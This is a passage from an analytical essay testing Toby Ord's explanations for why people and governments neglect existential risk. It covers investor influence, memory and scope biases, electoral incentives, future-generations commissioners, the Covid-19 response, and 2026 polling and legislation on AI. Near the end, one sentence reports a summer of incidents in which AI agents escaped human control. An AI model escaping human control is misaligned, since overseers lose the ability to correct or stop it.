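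Investors fund this work. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) report that companies were running 39 of the 72 projects then trying to build AI with broadly human abilities, and that fewer than 30 private companies maintain and develop the world's nuclear weapons. They also trace 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 companies. But many of those companies are state-owned, so private investors have less control over emissions than the figure suggests.

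Some investors have a selfish reason to object when a company risks a global disaster. A large pension fund owns a small part of almost every company, so if one of them causes a disaster, the fund loses on all the others. Kemp and colleagues argue that such "universal owners" should use their influence to reduce global risks. This would correct part of the problem Leigh describes, because the fund bears costs that the individual company ignores. But each fund still owns only a small share of the world economy and can leave the campaigning to others, so the funds face a version of the free-rider problem Ord describes.

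Selling a company's shares does little by itself to restrain it, because another investor buys them and the company's own funds do not change. Kemp and colleagues find that campaigns to sell shares work mainly by damaging an industry's reputation and preparing the way for regulation, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. Few investors have tried such campaigns against other global risks. British funds with "green" or "ethical" principles held about £81 billion in 2016, but none had made reducing global risk an explicit aim.

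*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that interest rates can indicate whether investors expect a catastrophe at all. People who expected to die soon would save less, and so would people who expected AI to make them much richer. Either belief, if common, should push up long-term interest rates after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low rates of the early 2020s as evidence that investors expected neither outcome soon. But low rates may show only that investors had not thought about the danger, and those who had could hardly hope to profit from being right about extinction. High rates would be ambiguous too, since they could reflect hopes of rapid growth or ordinary causes such as government borrowing.

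## How people and governments respond to rare, very large risks

Free-riding can't be the whole explanation when a rich country fails to pay for protection that would benefit its own citizens. Ord looks for other causes in how people judge danger and what politicians gain by acting on it.

### Dangers nobody can remember

Ord thinks the availability heuristic serves people well against most dangers but fails for existential risk. A flood or a train crash leaves vivid memories, and the public demands that it never happen again. Nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, so people have no example to recall, and the first one would leave no chance to learn from it. Ord adds that people find it hard to believe an unprecedented event will happen, even when experts warn that it is likely.

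The classic evidence concerns ordinary causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge how often people died from each of 41 causes. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. The researchers traced such errors to how often people hear about a cause of death and how easily they remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid the bias did not help.

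The same study found that people overestimated rare causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimated common ones. This is awkward for Ord because it shows that rarity alone does not make people dismiss a danger. But tornadoes kill people every year and the deaths reach the news, so the study cannot show how people judge something that has never happened.

Lichtenstein and her team concluded that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as homicides, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as deaths from heart disease. This is the study's best-known conclusion, and it is also in dispute. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur sums up his view as "biased media, but unbiased minds".

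For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely humanity was to go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese, compared with 6 per cent in a recent survey of 80 specialists. The public therefore does not seem to think the danger negligible.

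These answers may not reflect settled beliefs, since many people struggle with probabilities and the wording of a question can change the result. In an earlier study, only 3 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. But if the newer answers are roughly sincere, they are a problem for Ord's view that people are indifferent to existential risk mainly because they don't believe in it.

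In Ord's asteroid example, a risk of just over 10 per cent is enough to become the world's first priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, the median answers were higher, at 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. A visible asteroid might still alarm people more than an abstract percentage does.

### Numbers too large to feel

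The other psychological cause Ord gives is scope insensitivity. He observes that people treat "nuclear war" as a single kind of disaster. A war between two countries with a few weapons each might kill millions, while one in which each side fired thousands could kill a thousand times as many and perhaps end humanity's future. People are not a thousand times more concerned about the larger war, because their concern levels off well before the death toll reaches that scale.

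In the standard demonstration, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

The oil company Exxon funded this work after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on damage to nature. Defenders of such surveys replied that the interviewers had recruited people in shopping malls and had told them that even the largest loss was only about 2 per cent of the bird population, so all three losses sounded small. The economist Richard Carson later collected dozens of other surveys and found that most people offered more when they would get more. The offers seldom rose in proportion,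 but a household's income limits what it can promise.

These offers do not translate directly into public budgets. Government economists multiply the number of lives by the value of a statistical life, so they do not have to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. But scope insensitivity can affect spending earlier, when politicians and voters decide which dangers deserve analysis.

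Coleman and colleagues tested whether correcting the bias would change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the government's highest priority. All the participants then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, so the comparison made people take extinction more seriously. But it did not significantly change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and causes such as health care and education.

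In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities did not change either, and the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. A short online lesson is a weak intervention, but these results give little reason to think that teaching people to do this calculation would lead to more spending on preventing such disasters.

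### Whether extinction is a special kind of disaster

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about how most people would compare his two nuclear wars by putting a version of his question to more than two thousand people in Britain and the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from nothing to 80 per cent was worse than the step from 80 per cent to 100, or the reverse. Participants who chose the second step found extinction uniquely bad.

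Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| It kills zebras | 44 | 35 | Not asked |
| It makes people sterile | 47 | 29 | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | Not asked |
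| It kills people, but any survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Parfit was right about most people. Someone who simply counts deaths should give the same answer they did, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second, so their answer is not a case of scope insensitivity. Most participants left out the future. When the researchers mentioned it, or replaced the immediate deaths with sterility, more people found extinction uniquely bad, although the sterility version made no statistically significant difference among Americans.

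The happy future had the largest effect, which suggests that many people care about later generations when they have reason to think those lives will be good. In a separate survey, Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Ord asks for a more imaginative compassion that extends to people distant in time. The experiment supports that request better than it supports his claim about large numbers.

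These moral judgements do not always make preventing extinction a funding priority. Americans surveyed by Schubert and colleagues rated work against extinction as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care. But when Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

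The same researchers found a simpler reason why the public does not demand more, which is that people greatly overestimate current spending. The median American in their survey thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and that it should spend 11 per cent. Ord estimates that the real figure is below 0.001 per cent, so the typical guess was at least 2,000 times too high. A voter who believes that governments already spend trillions of dollars on the problem has little reason to complain about neglect. Few people would give up 11 per cent of the world's income, but even a small part of that amount would pay for everything Ord proposes.

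### What elections reward

Ord's political explanation begins with short terms of office. Politicians can easily postpone work on a danger that will not materialise during their term. Nobody punishes them for the delay, and other urgent problems always compete for their attention.

Governments have more reason to act early on existential risk when an organised group of voters rewards them for it. Such groups are strongest when a policy brings large benefits to a small part of society, because the people who benefit then have good reason to spend time and money campaigning. Protection from existential risk spreads its benefits over everyone, so it has no natural lobby. Ord thinks people can overcome this obstacle through moral commitment, as campaigners against slavery did on behalf of others.

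Ord also recalls that when he raised existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, they commonly responded with "genuine deep concern" and a feeling that the subject was "above my pay grade". People expect governments to handle problems too big for individuals, but this one seemed too big even for a national government. The evidence is only his recollection of private conversations, but if it is typical, those officials already believed in the danger, and learning more about it would not have settled who was responsible for addressing it.

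*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides better evidence about incentives by comparing American election results with data on natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so governments have an electoral reason to pass up very good investments.

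A family that receives a cheque after a flood knows who to thank, but few people notice the flood that a new levee prevented. Floods are frequent and well remembered, so if voters do not reward protection even against them, making existential risk more vivid would not remove the political problem. The incentive is weaker still for human extinction, because there would be no survivors to receive relief or vote for the party that provided it.

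National defence gets large budgets even though its success is just as hard to see, since nobody can point to the wars an army deterred. But soldiers, arms companies and the towns that depend on them gain directly from this spending, which supports Ord's point about lobbies.

### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Future generations can neither vote nor lobby. One remedy is to appoint somebody to speak for them.

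Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. Her opposition may have helped, but many others already opposed the road. Finland has had a parliamentary Committee for the Future since 1993. It prepares parliament's reply to each government's report on the future and rarely handles legislation.

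Both institutions have lasted, which is an achievement because the future generations they are meant to serve cannot vote. But neither controls a significant budget, and it is hard to name any spending on existential risk that either has changed. Wales has three million people and no army or foreign ministry, so even an excellent commissioner there could do little about engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

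In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take the interests of later generations into account. Fifteen months later, most of the same governments were deadlocked at the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord expected progress to take decades and to move roughly from international norms to treaties and institutions. On that view, a declaration is a reasonable beginning. He was encouraged that the United Nations had started to treat existential risk as a priority and that one British prime minister had quoted his book in a speech there. But he also estimated that most of the risk this century comes from fast-moving technologies, so a process that takes decades may finish too late.

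In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for the United Nations' *Human Development Report*, Ord (2022) considers an international institution rather than a national one. This fits his explanation of why governments neglect existential risk better than a national commissioner does, because the institution would be responsible for the whole world. But governments would have to create and fund it, and so far they have not.

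In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that those who study existential risk may not share most people's values. They describe much of the field as committed to a "techno-utopian" vision of humanity's future and warn against letting a small group with unusual moral views decide which risks everyone should run.

The survey by Schubert and colleagues helps quantify this objection. Among people who had chosen reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, compared with 23 per cent of the British public. A representative of future generations drawn from the first group would therefore weigh the far future very differently from most voters. This difference matters less for measures that also protect people alive today, such as vaccines, because people can support them without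 holding any particular view about the distant future. It matters most when people alive today would have to make large sacrifices for people who may exist in thousands of years.

### After Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic, which began just before *The Precipice* came out, was a hard test of Ord's psychological explanation that people neglect dangers because they cannot recall examples. If that explanation is right, a disease that killed millions and kept much of the world at home should have led to heavy spending on protection against the next pandemic.

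Ord expected Covid-19 to prompt governments to spend more on protection against pandemics. Biosecurity specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments overspend for a while after a disaster and then forget about it. The specialists' main worry was that the money would go only towards preventing a repeat of Covid-19, or would disappear once memories faded. Instead, governments spent little extra, and Ord called the spending disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

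Ord's book had suggested that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. He later observed that the COVID-19 pandemic did so for a few months in 2020, before people divided along the usual national and political lines, which weakens his asteroid example. He was also surprised by the public's indifference to the possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous to study them continued much as before.

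Governments were far better at responding to Covid-19 than at preparing for another pandemic. They had several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Healy and Malhotra's findings would lead us to expect this contrast, since voters could see the vaccines arrive. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they postponed its most disputed part, on how countries should share pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

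Defenders of the availability explanation can reply that people who lived through Covid-19 expect the next pandemic to resemble it. The disease killed a small fraction of those it infected, so remembering it may reassure people about pandemics. This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because the explanation would then predict neglect whether or not people vividly remember a pandemic.

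Nuclear weapons are a similar case, in which one donor's decision affected the budget more than the level of public fear did. Ord thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers substantially closer to war, and it certainly put the danger back in the news. In the same period, funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction collapsed because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of it, withdrew from the field.

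### Concern about AI comes before any catastrophe

The public has become worried about AI before any AI system has come close to destroying humanity. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of Americans are very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent are somewhat concerned. In the same September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

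Other surveys have found similar results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The ratio of Americans who were more concerned than excited to those who were more excited than concerned rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one by 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) puts that majority at 64 per cent.

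Seventy-three per cent is too many for a simple availability explanation, which predicts that people will ignore a catastrophe that has never happened. A subtler version could still be right, because people may judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it, and films and news reports make it easier to imagine. The September poll followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, and of warnings about such agents. Small failures like these can stand in for a catastrophe in people's minds, but asteroids and engineered pathogens have not produced similar incidents.

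People can also say they are "somewhat concerned" without giving anything up, and the pollsters did not ask them to choose between AI and other problems. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent said AI agents acting on their own. The fear is therefore broader than the risk of losing control of AI, which accounts for most of Ord's estimate.

Ord's political explanation fits better here, because federal law has lagged far behind public opinion. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Senate had a bill for an AI "kill switch" and another to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for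 a vote.

By early December there were three more serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress approved it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until the middle of 2028.

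Some of this delay is ordinary, since Congress is slow with most subjects and two of the three proposals appeared only that week. Ord stresses that the people who would benefit from safety are too scattered to form a lobby, but he leaves out that the companies that would bear the cost are few and rich. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes how opponents of regulation spent a year trying to override state laws and stall a federal one. Supporters of regulation have begun to organise too. In September, consumer groups joined AI safety organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards.

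Governments have moved faster where they did not need Congress. Illinois passed a law in July with support from both parties. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest AI accountability and safety framework in the country. Illinois has less than 0.2 per cent of the world's people, so on Ord's economic reasoning it had almost no incentive to act. The White House has told the developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.
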